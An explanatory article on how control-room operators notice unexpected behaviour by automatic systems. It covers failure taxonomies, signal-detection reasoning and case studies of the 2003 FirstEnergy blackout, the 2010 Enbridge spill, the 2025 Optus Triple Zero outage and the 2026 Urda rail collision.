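# How control-room staff detect unexpected behaviour by autonomous systems

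## What counts as unexpected behaviour by an automatic system, and who is meant to notice it?

Control-room staff supervise a plant or a network through screens, alarms and telephones. Power grids, refineries, pipelines, railways, telecom networks and air traffic services all depend on control rooms. Automatic equipment does most of the minute-by-minute control, while the operator, the person on duty, watches it, adjusts its targets and steps in when something goes wrong. Such equipment is called automation. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) uses the psychologist Raja Parasuraman's 1997 definition of automation as a machine, usually a computer, that performs a function a person used to perform. This definition covers both thermostats and AI agents. An autonomous system is automation that chooses and carries out control actions without a person approving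 each one.

Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule and Knowledge Taxonomy* that companies need operators at least for the situations that designers failed to foresee. Operators therefore have to notice trouble in a process they no longer run by hand, a difficulty that Lisanne Bainbridge counted among the "ironies of automation" in 1983.

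### From the sensor to the screen and back

A water company might want to keep a 100-cubic-metre tank 60 per cent full. Water enters through a motorised valve and customers draw it off at the other end. A pressure sensor at the bottom turns the weight of the water into an electrical signal, which electronics smooth and convert to a percentage. Several times a second, a controller (a small industrial computer beside the tank) compares this percentage with its target, called the setpoint. It opens the inlet valve a little if the level is low and closes it a little if the level is high, without any action by control-room staff.

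Control-room staff monitor the tank through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software that gathers remote measurements and sends commands. Every few seconds SCADA collects the level reading from the controller, stores it and updates the display. Before staff see the reading, it has passed through a sensor, a filter, the controller, a communications link and a database, and any of these can distort it, delay it or freeze it at its last value.

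Commands travel from the operator to the equipment. An operator who wants more water in reserve before a hot afternoon types in a higher setpoint, such as 70. SCADA passes it to the controller, which opens the valve. A switch on the valve then sends the valve's actual position back to the operator. On a power grid, operators use the same route to open a circuit breaker, the heavy switch that disconnects a line. Operators learn more from a screen that shows the valve or breaker moved than from one that shows only that the command was sent.

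Four more terms complete the picture:

- The mode determines who moves the valve. In automatic mode the controller does; in manual mode the valve stays put until the operator moves it.
- An interlock is a protective rule that overrides other commands. At this tank it shuts the inlet valve at 95 per cent, whatever the controller or the operator has ordered.
- An alarm signals an abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator, such as a level above 80 per cent.
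- The event log is a time-stamped record of state changes, commands and messages. Most entries, such as a valve moving from 40 to 45 per cent, need no response.

Now suppose that the sensor sticks at 60. The controller compares 60 with 60 and leaves the valve where it is. Overnight, customers draw 5 cubic metres an hour less than the inlet supplies, and the real level rises by 5 percentage points an hour. The screen shows a flat line at 60, just as it would for a well-controlled tank. The alarm at 80 does not sound because it uses the same sensor. After seven hours the water reaches 95 per cent and the interlock shuts the valve, if the interlock has its own float switch. This is a silent failure, in which a monitoring or control function stops working without any sign. An operator could have caught it earlier only by comparing the displayed level with something else, such as the flow rates,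 which would have shown more water flowing in than out while the displayed level stayed the same.

### Intention and expectation

To decide whether behaviour is unexpected, engineers usually compare it with what the company intended, such as holding a tank's water level at 60, while psychologists compare it with what the operator expected. *Automation Surprise in Air Traffic Control* (Meyer, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) adopts Palmer's 1995 definition: an automation surprise occurs when automation behaves differently from what its operator expects. The automation may fail to do something the operator counted on, or it may do something other than what the operator told it to do.

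The two yardsticks can give different results. Operators may be surprised when a controller closes a valve for a sound reason they have forgotten, even though nothing is faulty, whereas the stuck sensor is a fault that goes unnoticed for seven hours. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, define the surprise as coming at the end, when the crew notices something strange, by which time the mismatch may already have had serious consequences. For a control room, the dangerous period runs from the departure from intention until staff notice it.

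De Boer and Dekker also list three usual ingredients, taken from earlier research: the automation acts without an immediately preceding command from a person, the user's mental model (their working picture of how the automation behaves) has gaps, and feedback about what the automation is doing or about to do is weak. All three could easily occur at the tank. Suppose an engineer programs the setpoint to rise to 75 at midnight, when electricity is cheap. A new operator doesn't know about the program, and the display shows the level but not the setpoint. At twenty past midnight, the operator sees the level rising and suspects a jammed valve.

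This operator lacks situation awareness. Mica Endsley's model, which Meyer and colleagues use, divides it into three levels: perceiving the state of the process, understanding what it means and projecting where it is heading. The operator at the tank has perceived the rise correctly but misunderstood what it means, and so projects an overflow when the program will stop at 75.

Automation can mislead people in this way even when it controls nothing. *Safety Assessment 2030* (Meyer, Bjursten Carlsson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, which disappeared on 8 March 2014. Air traffic controllers lost the aircraft's transponder signal at 17:20. The airline's operations centre had a flight tracker that still showed the aircraft on its way, and staff there assumed that the tracker was exchanging signals with it. Controllers in Kuala Lumpur passed the positions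 on to their colleagues in Ho Chi Minh City. The operations centre did not tell Kuala Lumpur until 19:30 that the tracker was projecting the planned flight and was unreliable for locating an aircraft. The tracker had worked as designed, but for more than two hours controllers in both cities had mistaken its calculated positions for observed ones.

### How often it happens, and who notices

Meyer and colleagues, who work with the Swedish air navigation service LFV, asked en-route controllers in Malmö and Stockholm about times their automation had surprised them. (The 2024 report lists 48 respondents and the 2025 slides list 47.) This automation gathers and analyses information, for instance by calculating some minutes ahead whether two flights will come too close to each other, but it does not steer aircraft. Even so, the controllers reported an average of 0.6 surprises per shift, according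 to the slides.

Pilots, whose automation flies the aircraft, report far fewer surprises than the Swedish controllers. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed Dutch airline pilots and estimated about three surprises a year for each pilot, with an undesired aircraft state in fewer than a tenth of the cases they reviewed. Meyer and colleagues quote a somewhat higher rate for the flight deck, one every 2.6 months. Part of the gap between the two professions may come from what people call a surprise. The controllers mostly described curiosity, mild irritation or brief confusion, whereas pilots' reactions range up to startle.

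When asked what had contributed to their most recent surprise, 42 per cent of the controllers named a system malfunction, 23 per cent a lack of system knowledge and 23 per cent an unclear display. None named fatigue. The conflict calculation was responsible for 80 per cent of the cases in which the display was unclear or false. One controller complained that "it didn't indicate a conflict, then suddenly it did, and then it didn't again". Incident reports from Malmö show how this can happen. The software predicts each flight's path from aircraft performance tables, the flight plan, radar data and manual entries, and a change in one of them can alter the prediction. In one example it calculated two climb profiles, only one of which took account of a military zone. According to the report, both can arise for the same flight.

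"Malfunction" is a difficult survey answer to interpret. Pilots in the Dutch survey gave it as a cause of 63 per cent of the surprises. De Boer and Dekker infer that these pilots had not understood the system, because aircraft systems seldom break, though some of the systems may have been broken. Their inference is still a reason to treat the Swedish figure of 42 per cent with caution, since some of those cases may have been software that worked as written but puzzled its user.

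The operator on duty is meant to notice unexpected behaviour, and in the surveys the operator usually did. Of 176 pilots who answered the question, 89 per cent had discovered the surprise themselves; an alerting system had warned 7 per cent, and a fellow pilot had told 5 per cent. Meyer and colleagues reported in 2024 that no surprise had contributed to a loss of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, and they credited early detection by the controllers. In the 2025 slides, however, 4 per cent of controllers associated surprises with some risk of such a loss. These surveys can collect only the surprises that somebody noticed and remembered, so they do not show how many went undiscovered. To count those, a researcher needs an independent record of when the automation went wrong, from a simulator script or an accident investigation.

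### Four ways for automation to go wrong

In 2023, Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson proposed a taxonomy of automation failure. They started from aviation accidents, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the automation worked as designed but acted on false sensor data. They argued that experimenters defined failure too narrowly, typically as an automatic function stopping. Their taxonomy sorts mechanisms, or characteristic patterns in how an event unfolds, into four classes. The examples in the table apply the taxonomy to the tank.

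| Class | What goes wrong | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | A hardware fault, a programming error, faulty control logic or a loss of power makes the automation's own output missing, inaccurate or spurious | The controller loses power and the valve stays where it was |
| Systemic automation failure | Automation receives bad input, works against other automation, hides a fault elsewhere or runs outside the conditions it was built for | The sensor sticks at 60 and a healthy controller lets the tank fill |
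| Breakdown in human-automation interaction | The design hides modes, goals or limits from the operator, gives misleading support or blocks a necessary action | After a restart the controller comes back in manual mode, and one small letter on the screen changes |
| Human or organisational slip or misconception | People set automation up wrongly, switch it off by accident, or work with poor training or unsuitable policies | A technician selects manual mode for maintenance and forgets to switch back |

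Every device may pass its own self-test during a systemic failure. The stuck sensor is one example. Another kind occurs when two automatic systems work against each other. Suppose an energy-saving program stops the supply pump whenever electricity is expensive. The tank's water level falls, and the level controller opens the inlet valve further and further to compensate. Both systems have worked as programmed, but when the pump restarts, it pushes water through a fully open valve and the tank surges.

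Automation can also hide a failing component. If the outlet pipe cracks and leaks 3 cubic metres an hour, the level controller lets in 3 more, and the level stays at 60. The leak shows only in the inflow and the valve position. As the leak grows, the valve opens further, until it is fully open and the level starts to drop. By then the leak is large, but it looks new to the operator because the controller had kept the level steady.

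Skraaning describes much the same scenarios in nuclear plants, where automatic systems may keep pursuing their targets while a process failure goes undetected, mask such a failure, or counteract one another. His group is testing operators one at a time on a simulator of a small modular reactor to learn how systemic failures affect their performance and what might help them. Such experiments are uncommon. Reviewers used the taxonomy to classify 93 staged failures from studies of driving automation. They found that 82 involved hidden or unexpected modes, and that only two studies had staged a systemic failure.

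### The dispute over the taxonomy

The journal that published the taxonomy invited replies and printed fifteen, several of which concerned where "the automation" ends. Skraaning and Jamieson had earlier run a simulator experiment in which nuclear crews worked with an automated procedure. A relief valve failed to close, so the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step and the procedure could not continue. Some critics held that this was not an automation failure, since the broken part was a valve. Van Paassen and colleagues define automation failure from the operator's point of view. Operators care about the function and regard any loss of it as a failure of the automation, even though a purist may exclude sensors and actuators. This boundary is more practical for studying detection, because operators see a symptom first and learn the cause later, if at all.

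Van Paassen and colleagues also offer four classes, based on how people and automation interact. In a basic failure, a sensor, actuator, power supply or other part fails. In a design-induced failure, everything runs as programmed, but in a situation the designers did not foresee or towards a goal the user does not share. Coordination failures arise when operators cannot observe, understand or redirect what the automation does. Systemic failures come from interactions between several automatic functions. One of their examples is a Turkish Airlines flight that crashed near Amsterdam in 2009. The automatic throttle reduced power after wrongly entering a landing mode, while the autopilot held the aircraft on its descent path until it stalled. Skraaning and Jamieson found that the two schemes largely overlap and said that no framework has a stronger claim than the others.

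Critics who wanted a tool for preventing accidents complained that the taxonomy mixes causes with effects. For example, it lists accidental deactivation as a human slip, although a badly designed switch may have caused it. They added that a separate class for human slips invites investigators to blame the operator. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they wanted realistic failures for experiments and had never set out to model causes. On blame, they pointed out that most entries in the class already named poor usability, inadequate training, workload or company policy, and they reworded some of the others. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that a taxonomy may not directly improve anyone's understanding of how to prevent failures, but could help testers identify hazards in systems before and during use.

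The most damaging objection to the taxonomy is that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the different classes of failure. A review of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents gave no clear sign that outcomes depended on the kind of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson accepted that the evidence was missing and pointed to the reactor experiments as the way to get it. A difference is plausible, because a controller that loses power can trigger its own fault message, whereas operators can detect a leak behind a working controller only by comparing two instruments. Until experiments test this with operators, the taxonomy is better used as a checklist of possible failures than to predict which ones people will miss.

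### Noticing as a problem of signal detection

Operators can rarely be certain whether something is wrong, and signal detection theory describes the decisions they make. At each check of the tank, there is either a fault or no fault, and the operator either acts on a suspicion or lets it pass. Acting on a real fault is a hit, and letting one pass is a miss. Acting when nothing is wrong is a false alarm, and not acting is a correct rejection. The response criterion is the amount of evidence the operator demands before acting.

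Suppose the operator calculates the expected level from the flow meters and compares it with the displayed level. The meters are imprecise, so in a healthy tank the gap varies around zero with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. An hour after the sensor sticks, the gap varies around 5 points with the same spread. If the gaps are normally distributed, an operator who acts on any gap above 4 points catches 69 per cent of faults at that stage and raises a false alarm in 2.3 per cent of checks on a healthy tank. Lowering the threshold to 3 points increases the faults caught to 84 per cent and the false alarms to 6.7 per cent.

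Those false alarms far outnumber correct suspicions because faults are rare. If one check in every 1,000 involves a fault, the 3-point criterion produces about 67 false alarms per 1,000 checks, and roughly one suspicion in 80 is correct. With a 4-point criterion, about one in 34 is correct. An operator who adopts a stricter criterion after weeks of groundless suspicions is responding sensibly, but will miss more faults. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists monitoring for unexpected, infrequent events among the weak points of human controllers.

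Moving the criterion reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the company has to make faulty tanks easier to tell apart from healthy ones. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how easy this is as the distance between the two averages divided by the spread. With the old meters it is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. Better meters that halve the spread raise it to 5, and the 3-point criterion then catches 98 per cent of faults and gives false alarms in about 0.1 per cent of checks of healthy tanks.

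An alarm is also a detector, with a criterion that an engineer chose in advance. Meyer and colleagues' 2024 report mentions conflict warnings that were absent (misses), misleading, or superfluous (false alarms). The operator then has to judge whether the alarm is right, often with no other evidence. At the tank, no reasonable setting of the 80 per cent alarm would have caught the stuck sensor, because the alarm relied on that sensor alone for the level. An alarm triggered by a mismatch between the displayed level and the flow meters could have caught it within an hour or two.

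## What happened when control rooms relied on automated reports?

Accident investigators can use computer records and telephone recordings to work out how many minutes passed between a system departing from its intended behaviour and somebody on duty realising it. Surveys of operators don't provide this information. The four cases below come from a power grid, an oil pipeline, a mobile phone network and a high-speed railway. Investigators finished with the first two long ago. The third has an independent review and a court case in progress, and the inquiry into the fourth has barely started.

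### FirstEnergy, 14 August 2003

The power company FirstEnergy supervised the grid of northern Ohio from a control room in Akron. Its operators relied on a computer system that displayed an alarm and made a log entry whenever a measurement crossed a limit or a line tripped, meaning that its circuit breakers opened automatically. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which the two governments set up to investigate the blackout, reconstructed that afternoon's events in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2004).

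At 14:14 the alarm software stopped processing new events, but the operators received no message that it had stopped. Their screens still displayed grid measurements, and the alarm list stopped growing, as it also does when there are no new events.

Between 14:20 and 14:25 several remote terminals in substations stopped working, and each failure automatically paged the IT staff. The operators heard about one dead terminal at 14:36, when a technician arriving for his shift phoned to report it. At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm software failed. Its programs moved automatically to a backup server, but the alarm program was still stuck, and the backup failed at 14:54. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds.

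The IT staff restarted the main server by 15:08. Their diagnostics showed every expected program running, so they believed they had solved the problem. The alarm program was running but still frozen. The IT staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving, and the operators did not complain because they did not know the alarms had stopped. For about an hour, the operators were unaware of a serious computer failure that others in their company knew about.

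Meanwhile the grid was losing its main lines into the Cleveland area. Three 345-kilovolt lines tripped after touching trees that had grown too tall beneath them:

- At 15:05 the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped while carrying about 44 per cent of its rated load.
- At 15:32 the Hanna–Juniper line, which had taken on some of the lost line's power, tripped at about 88 per cent.
- At 15:41 the Star–South Canton line tripped at about 93 per cent.

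None of the three trips produced an alarm in Akron.

Neighbouring organisations noticed more than FirstEnergy's control room did. The Star–South Canton line, which FirstEnergy shared with American Electric Power (AEP), tripped and reconnected at 14:27. AEP telephoned about it at 14:32 and called again at 15:19 with confirmation from equipment at the substation. FirstEnergy's operator answered that he had received no alarms and saw no problem. At 15:36 the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw the reliability of the regional grid, called to warn of an overload if the Hanna–Juniper line failed. The line had failed four minutes earlier, but MISO did not know this when the call began.

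At 15:42 one operator saw a pattern in the calls and told the IT staff that people were reporting trips and that nothing seemed to be updating on the computers. This is the first evidence the task force found that anyone in the control room had recognised the failure, which had begun 88 minutes earlier. The task force found no sign that he told the other operators at that moment.

By then lower-voltage lines around Akron were failing as well. At 16:05 another 345-kilovolt line, Sammis–Star, tripped under the load, and the disturbance spread beyond Ohio. Within about eight minutes some 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario had lost power. The task force calculated that the operators could have prevented the spread by disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped, but they never ordered this.

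GE Energy, which had supplied the software, took weeks to find the fault, as Kevin Poulsen described in *Tracking the Blackout Bug* (2004). It was a race condition, an error that appears only when two parts of a program act in a particular order. Two processes accessed the same data at the same time and corrupted it, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop. Unprocessed events then piled up until the server failed. Ordinary testing had missed the fault because it could occur only within a very short window of time.

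The alarm failure was one cause among several. The task force also blamed FirstEnergy for failing to understand how weak its system was and failing to keep trees clear of its lines, and the regional bodies for weak support. MISO's software for estimating the state of the grid had not worked properly for most of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had switched off its automatic trigger to correct an error and forgotten to switch it back on. Working alarms would have given the operators an hour to reduce the load after the first line tripped at 15:05, although they would not have kept branches off the lines.

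### Enbridge Line 6B, 25–26 July 2010

Unlike the operators in Akron, who had no alarms to interpret, operators at the Canadian pipeline company Enbridge seven years later received correct alarms but explained them away. They worked in Edmonton, Alberta, and ran Line 6B, a 30-inch oil pipeline across southern Michigan. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the events in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). All times are Michigan time.

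At 17:58 on 25 July, as operators were finishing a planned shutdown of the line, the pipe broke open near the town of Marshall. Pressure at the nearby pump station collapsed, and the leak-detection software raised an alarm within minutes.

The leak-detection software compares the oil that enters a stretch of pipe with the oil that leaves it, allowing for changes in how much the pipe holds. If more goes in than comes out, the pipe may be leaking. The calculation becomes unreliable when the pressure somewhere falls so low that part of the oil vaporises and leaves a gap in the liquid, which pipeline staff call column separation. This is harmless and common around a shutdown, particularly where a line crosses hills. The analyst who supported the software attributed the alarm to column separation, and the operators accepted this.

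Control-room staff had a reason to diagnose column separation, because pressure had dropped during a shutdown, when it is supposed to drop. But a rupture also lowers the pressure and can itself cause column separation, so staff could be right about the column separation and still miss the rupture.

At 21:25 a resident called 911 about a bad smell. Firefighters searched for a gas leak and found nothing. More calls followed during the night and the next morning, but neither the callers nor the emergency services contacted Enbridge.

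At 04:04 the operators restarted the line on schedule, and the leak alarms came back. The staff again suspected column separation and kept pumping for about an hour to refill the gap, then stopped. They tried again at 07:20 and pumped for about half an hour, with more alarms. After a spill in 1991, the company had adopted a rule that operators must shut a line down if they could not explain an abnormal condition within ten minutes, but both restarts lasted longer than that.

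Pumping could help staff tell a gap in the oil (column separation) from a leak. A gap has a limited volume, so once it is full, oil should come out at the far end about as fast as the pumps push it in. The longer oil went in without coming out, the less likely column separation became. Staff noticed that the volumes didn't match and discussed whether the line might be leaking, but after two failed pumping attempts they were still considering a third. A regional manager doubted that the line had ruptured because nobody had telephoned to report oil.

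At 11:17 an employee of a local gas utility called the Edmonton control room to say that oil was running into a creek, and the operators began closing valves within minutes. The pipeline had ruptured 17 hours and 19 minutes before the call. The two restarts had pumped out about 81 per cent of the roughly 843,000 gallons (3.2 million litres) that the NTSB estimated had escaped.

The NTSB traced the rupture to cracks and corrosion under a loosened coating, which Enbridge's maintenance programme had failed to deal with. It attributed the long delay mainly to inadequate training of the control-room staff. That criticism is reasonable, since the staff knew a great deal about column separation but seem to have had little practice in recognising a rupture. However, inadequate training does not fully account for how operators, analysts and supervisors reinforced one another's explanation through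 the night.

### Optus, 18 September 2025

On 18 September 2025, a network change at Optus, Australia's second-largest telecommunications company, stopped most calls to the emergency number 000 in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales. Optus commissioned a review from Kerry Schott, a former director of the national broadband company NBN, and released it on 18 December.

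Engineers from Optus's contractor Nokia were upgrading eighteen firewalls, which control traffic between parts of the network. Fifteen upgrades had gone well, and they started the sixteenth soon after midnight. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a software engineer's commentary on the review, recounts that an engineer had doubts about the procedure and isolated the firewall as a precaution. Nobody had diverted the traffic first. The engineers had not diverted it in the six previous upgrades of this type of firewall either, but that had done no harm because they had not isolated the equipment.

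RNZ (2025) reported that Optus had given Nokia incorrect instructions and that Nokia had selected and approved the wrong method. Three Nokia engineers had reviewed the 2022 method document without noticing that it lacked a step to divert traffic. The planners had also classified the change as having no impact.

Ordinary calls were rerouted automatically but emergency calls were not, which made the failure hard to see. An engineer who tested the network with an ordinary call would have got through, and customers had no general outage to complain about.

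According to Schott, the only significant difference between how Optus and other Australian networks handled these calls was the setting of a timer that limited how long an emergency call kept trying to connect. Optus had cut it from 600 seconds to 10 after certain phones had trouble reaching Triple Zero, so that they could retry sooner. Other companies used between 150 and 600 seconds, and Optus went back to 600 after the outage. The society TelSoc, reproducing a summary of trade press coverage, listed as unresolved why so many emergency calls failed to "camp on", or connect through another company's network.

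#### Alerts, checks and callers

During the upgrade, monitoring produced one alert at Nokia and another at Optus. The Nokia engineers took theirs for a false alarm caused by the upgrade. The Optus engineers opened an incident and asked Nokia's command centre whether the alert was related to the upgrade, but nobody investigated further. Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* quotes Schott as writing that the early alerts got "only cursory attention".

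Engineers did not notice that the rate of failed calls was rising when they checked whether the upgrade had succeeded. The company also monitored Triple Zero calls separately, but only as a national total, which probably made the failures hard to see. According to figures from the news agency AAP, 455 of 605 emergency calls failed in the affected part of the network. Over an outage of almost 14 hours, that is an average of about 33 failures an hour, presumably fewer before dawn, mixed in with every successful call from the rest of the country.

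Five customers told the Optus call centre that they could not reach Triple Zero. According to Newell, its staff treated the reports as faults in the callers' phones or local area and worked through the usual troubleshooting. Stephen Rue, the chief executive, said a few days after the outage that "there were no red flags for the contact centre" because the company had not detected the failures in its network, The Nightly reported. The call centre was thus waiting for confirmation of a fault from network staff, who were not hearing from the customers who had found it.

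Accounts differ on when Optus understood the problem. The Nightly put it at almost midday, when the company stopped the upgrade and restored emergency calls. AAP reported Schott's finding that Optus took 13 hours to understand the problem and then minutes to fix it. Thirteen hours from shortly after midnight would be early afternoon. The two-hour time difference between Perth and Sydney may explain part of the gap, but Schott's inquiry deserves more weight than Rue's first statements because it was later and fuller. Newell reported that Optus learnt how many calls had failed only later, between 20:00 and midnight.

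Information Age noted that early reports linked the outage to four deaths, but by July 2026 it gave the number as two (Information Age, 2026). That month the regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA, 2026), took Optus Mobile to the Federal Court. It alleges 1,005 breaches of each of two duties, to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to the right place. That figure is more than twice the number of failed calls in the review, and the court has not yet ruled.

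#### Carelessness or an ambiguous signal?

Schott attributed the mistakes to a lack of care and of discipline in following procedure. She called it astounding that engineers could overlook an alert because of upgrade work, when that work might have caused the problem. Surfing Complexity rejects this reading because the engineers did follow a procedure, which their colleagues had reviewed and approved, but the procedure was wrong. It also points out that signals during maintenance are often ambiguous and that the review made little effort to find out why the engineers thought it sensible to dismiss this one.

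If upgrades regularly set off harmless alerts, an engineer who assumes the next one is harmless will usually be right, much like the tank operator who demands stronger evidence after weeks of groundless suspicions. But the engineers could also have used the failure rate, which was available in the checks after the upgrade. A rise that lasted after the work ended would have been hard to blame on the upgrade. The review leaves open how those checks displayed the rate and whether a busy engineer could reasonably have seen it change.

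### Urda, 28 October 2026

At Urda, a computer fault disabled the train protection on 63 kilometres of the Madrid–Seville high-speed line. The failure was obvious, and the system failed safe by bringing the trains to a halt. Twenty-two minutes later, one of the trains ran into the back of another, and 69 people died.

The protection system, LZB, continuously monitors a train's speed and can apply the emergency brakes. When it is unavailable, drivers follow trackside signals, helped by ASFA, a simpler system that checks the train only at certain points. Staff of Adif, the public company that manages Spain's railway infrastructure, direct traffic from a control room at Madrid's Atocha station and give drivers instructions by telephone during an LZB fault.

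The stationary train belonged to the private company Iryo and carried 152 people. The train behind it, an AVE high-speed train of the state company Renfe, carried 386. Bustos (2026) reported in *La AITAT detalla el accidente de Urda en su primer informe* that Spain's accident investigation authority, AITAT, published a note the day after the crash with the data from its first 24 hours and warned that the note contained no definitive conclusions.

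The sequence below combines several accounts. SUR in English's *Spain train crash first official report* (2026) describes AITAT's note and the call recordings. laSexta's *La caja negra del Iryo muestra que la maquinista trató de reportar* and Antena 3's *La caja negra del Iryo revela que la maquinista llamó* relay what the newspaper El Mundo published from the Iryo train's data recorder. The AVE's movements come from a preliminary reconstruction in SUR in English's *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track* (2026).

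| Time | On the line | Calls and commands |
|---|---|---|
| 08:31 | LZB fails and trains begin to stop | The Iryo driver tries three or four times to reach Atocha, without an answer |
| 08:36 | The AVE is stationary | Atocha tells the AVE driver to restart LZB and resume at normal speed |
| 08:38 | The Iryo stops at signal E242, at the entrance to Urda station | Its driver gets through to Atocha |
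| 08:41 | The Iryo is stationary | Atocha authorises the Iryo to continue |
| 08:43 | The AVE's first recorded movement | Adif clears signal E242, and the Iryo driver tries to restart her equipment and fails |
| 08:47 | The AVE averages 214 km/h | |
| 08:48 | The Iryo is still stationary | Its driver tells Atocha that she cannot start |
| 08:50 | | She tells Iryo's own operations centre the same |
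| 08:53 | The AVE hits the Iryo from behind | |
| 08:54 | | Iryo's centre informs Atocha of the collision |
| 09:12 | | Adif announces that it has suspended traffic |

AITAT estimated an impact speed of 160 to 200 km/h, pending data from the AVE's recorder. The higher speeds in the reconstruction are also provisional.

#### The warning on the driver's display

The failing system still displayed useful information. According to La Voz de Galicia's *Los documentos que prueban el error en el protocolo ferroviario* (2026), the AVE's cab display showed a target speed of 000 km/h. Under the drivers' rule book, this meant that a train occupied the track somewhere between the AVE and the entry signal of the next station. The driver stopped and called Atocha to report the reading.

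The operator at Atocha could choose between standard orders. LZB-3, the order for an occupied section, requires the driver to proceed on sight, at no more than 40 km/h and slowly enough to stop short of an obstacle. The operator instead dictated LZB-4, which requires the driver to restart the equipment and continue at normal speed, up to 200 km/h with ASFA. The AVE driver asked whether the operator really meant normal speed. The driver of another Iryo train, about 50 kilometres away, reportedly received a similar order, recognised it as wrong and insisted on going slower.

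If this account is right, the automation correctly reported the danger, and the control room received the report by telephone. The report was a code that someone had to translate into "there is a train ahead of you" while the drivers of six trains stopped by the same fault were calling in.

#### The minister's account and the investigators' note

*Spain's Transport Minister directly blames Atocha control centre for deadly train crash* (SUR in English, 2026) reports that Óscar Puente, the transport minister at the time, who later resigned, blamed the crash on the control room's orders. Puente said the staff could see on their screens that one train was approaching and another was standing still, but broke two basic rules: to hold the second train until the first had cleared the section, and to have trains run on sight in degraded conditions. According to Puente, they had five minutes to warn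 the AVE after the Iryo driver's last call to Atocha. He argued that stress was not a sufficient explanation, because the operator was trained, had worked that sector since February and was two hours into the shift, with an assistant and a supervisor at hand. He also said that he had never used the term "human error" and that the inquiry should also look at procedures, training and supervision.

The investigators' note was more cautious and left all hypotheses open. It described "a chain of faults, instructions and actions", including the LZB fault, that may have led to the collision without the necessary barriers taking effect. By then the investigators had listened to the recordings, viewed the control room's camera footage and collected logs from the signalling equipment, but had not yet been able to interview the drivers or the operators.

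The braking figures support Puente on the five minutes. *Why did the alarms at Atocha's control post not go off* (Igea, 2026) gives braking distances of about two kilometres from 200 km/h and three from 250 km/h, with a braking time of a little over 100 seconds at most. Someone who reached the AVE driver by about 08:51 could probably still have prevented the collision, but the figures don't show whether anyone had realised there was a reason to act.

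His claim about the screens is harder to assess. Libertad Digital's *Desaparece del sistema de Adif el primer parte de incidencia* (2026) reported that Adif's first incident record listed three faults besides the loss of LZB: problems with the railway's radio system, a loss of voltage at Urda, and brief, intermittent losses of information from the track circuits. Track circuits detect electrically whether a train is on a stretch of line, so the operators' display may have been incomplete if they dropped out at the wrong moment. The report comes from a single outlet, which cites a document it has seen and unnamed company sources. Those sources say the record has since vanished from Adif's system. Nobody has shown that the gaps affected the section where the Iryo stood.

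When Adif cleared signal E242 for the Iryo, the signal before it, which the AVE would pass, also turned green. ASFA therefore gave the AVE driver no warning. Puente himself asked why the equipment allowed a green signal towards a section with a train in it, but he did not explain it.

It is also not known whether any alarm sounded at Atocha. Igea, who relied on unnamed sources in the first hours after the crash, listed this as an unanswered question. He described a traffic management system there called Da Vinci, which helps keep trains apart, and wrote that at least five people should have been monitoring the two trains. The control-room operators later issued a statement, reported in Telecinco's *El comunicado del Puesto de Mando de ADIF en Atocha* (2026). They called the leaked recordings fragmentary and out of context, and said that Adif had not added staff to match the growth in high-speed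 traffic. An overloaded control room could explain why the Iryo driver's calls went unanswered, but so could a radio fault.

There have been few later findings so far. Five investigators returned to the site on 26 and 27 November to look for anything the earlier visits had missed. According to El Español's *La AITAT despliega a técnicos aéreos y marítimos en Urda* (2026), AITAT had published only its first note by early December, the inquiry was at a very early stage, and six of the fifteen posts in the railway branch were vacant. AITAT in principle has one year to publish a final report. Until it does, the evidence supports a sequence of events and a wrong order, but there is little evidence of what the operators saw or believed.

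### Missing reports and misread reports

In each case some reports never reached the operators, while others reached them and lost out to a more comfortable explanation.

| Case | Did not reach the operators | Reached them |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | Alarms for the line trips, and the news that the servers had failed | AEP's calls, which they set aside because no alarm matched |
| Enbridge | Residents' calls about the smell, which went to 911 | Leak alarms, which they explained as column separation |
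| Optus | A regional count of failed emergency calls, and the complaints of five customers | Two alerts, which engineers put down to the upgrade |
| Urda | Undetermined: possibly track-circuit information or an alarm | The AVE driver's reading of 000 km/h and the Iryo driver's calls; how the operators understood them is undetermined |

A report can also be false. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a light showed that a valve had been commanded to close, not whether it had closed. The green signal at Urda may turn out to be another false report.

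A company can deal with missing reports by fixing how they reach the control room, for example with a separate check on the alarm software, a regional count, or a telephone number that firefighters know. Misread reports are harder to deal with because staff already have the information. Enbridge's staff would have attributed another alarm to column separation too. They needed a test that could prove this harmless explanation wrong, such as a limit on how much oil they would pump into a supposed gap.

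The two problems also made each other worse. Operators in Akron doubted phone reports because no alarms had sounded, while a manager at Enbridge doubted the alarms because no one had phoned to report a problem. Optus call-centre staff doubted customers because the network staff had reported nothing. In each case, people took the lack of a report as evidence that nothing was wrong, which is sound only when the source of such reports is known to be working.

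This effect can be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an operator would normally give a neighbour's report of a line trip a 90 per cent chance of being right. The alarm system misses one trip in 1,000 when it works, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it has failed unnoticed. If the line really tripped, the chance of no alarm is then about 1.1 per cent, nearly all of it because the system may have failed. When no alarm sounds, the operator should therefore lower the 90 per cent to about 9 per cent. A second, independent report of equal quality raises it to about 47 per cent, and a third to about 89 per cent.

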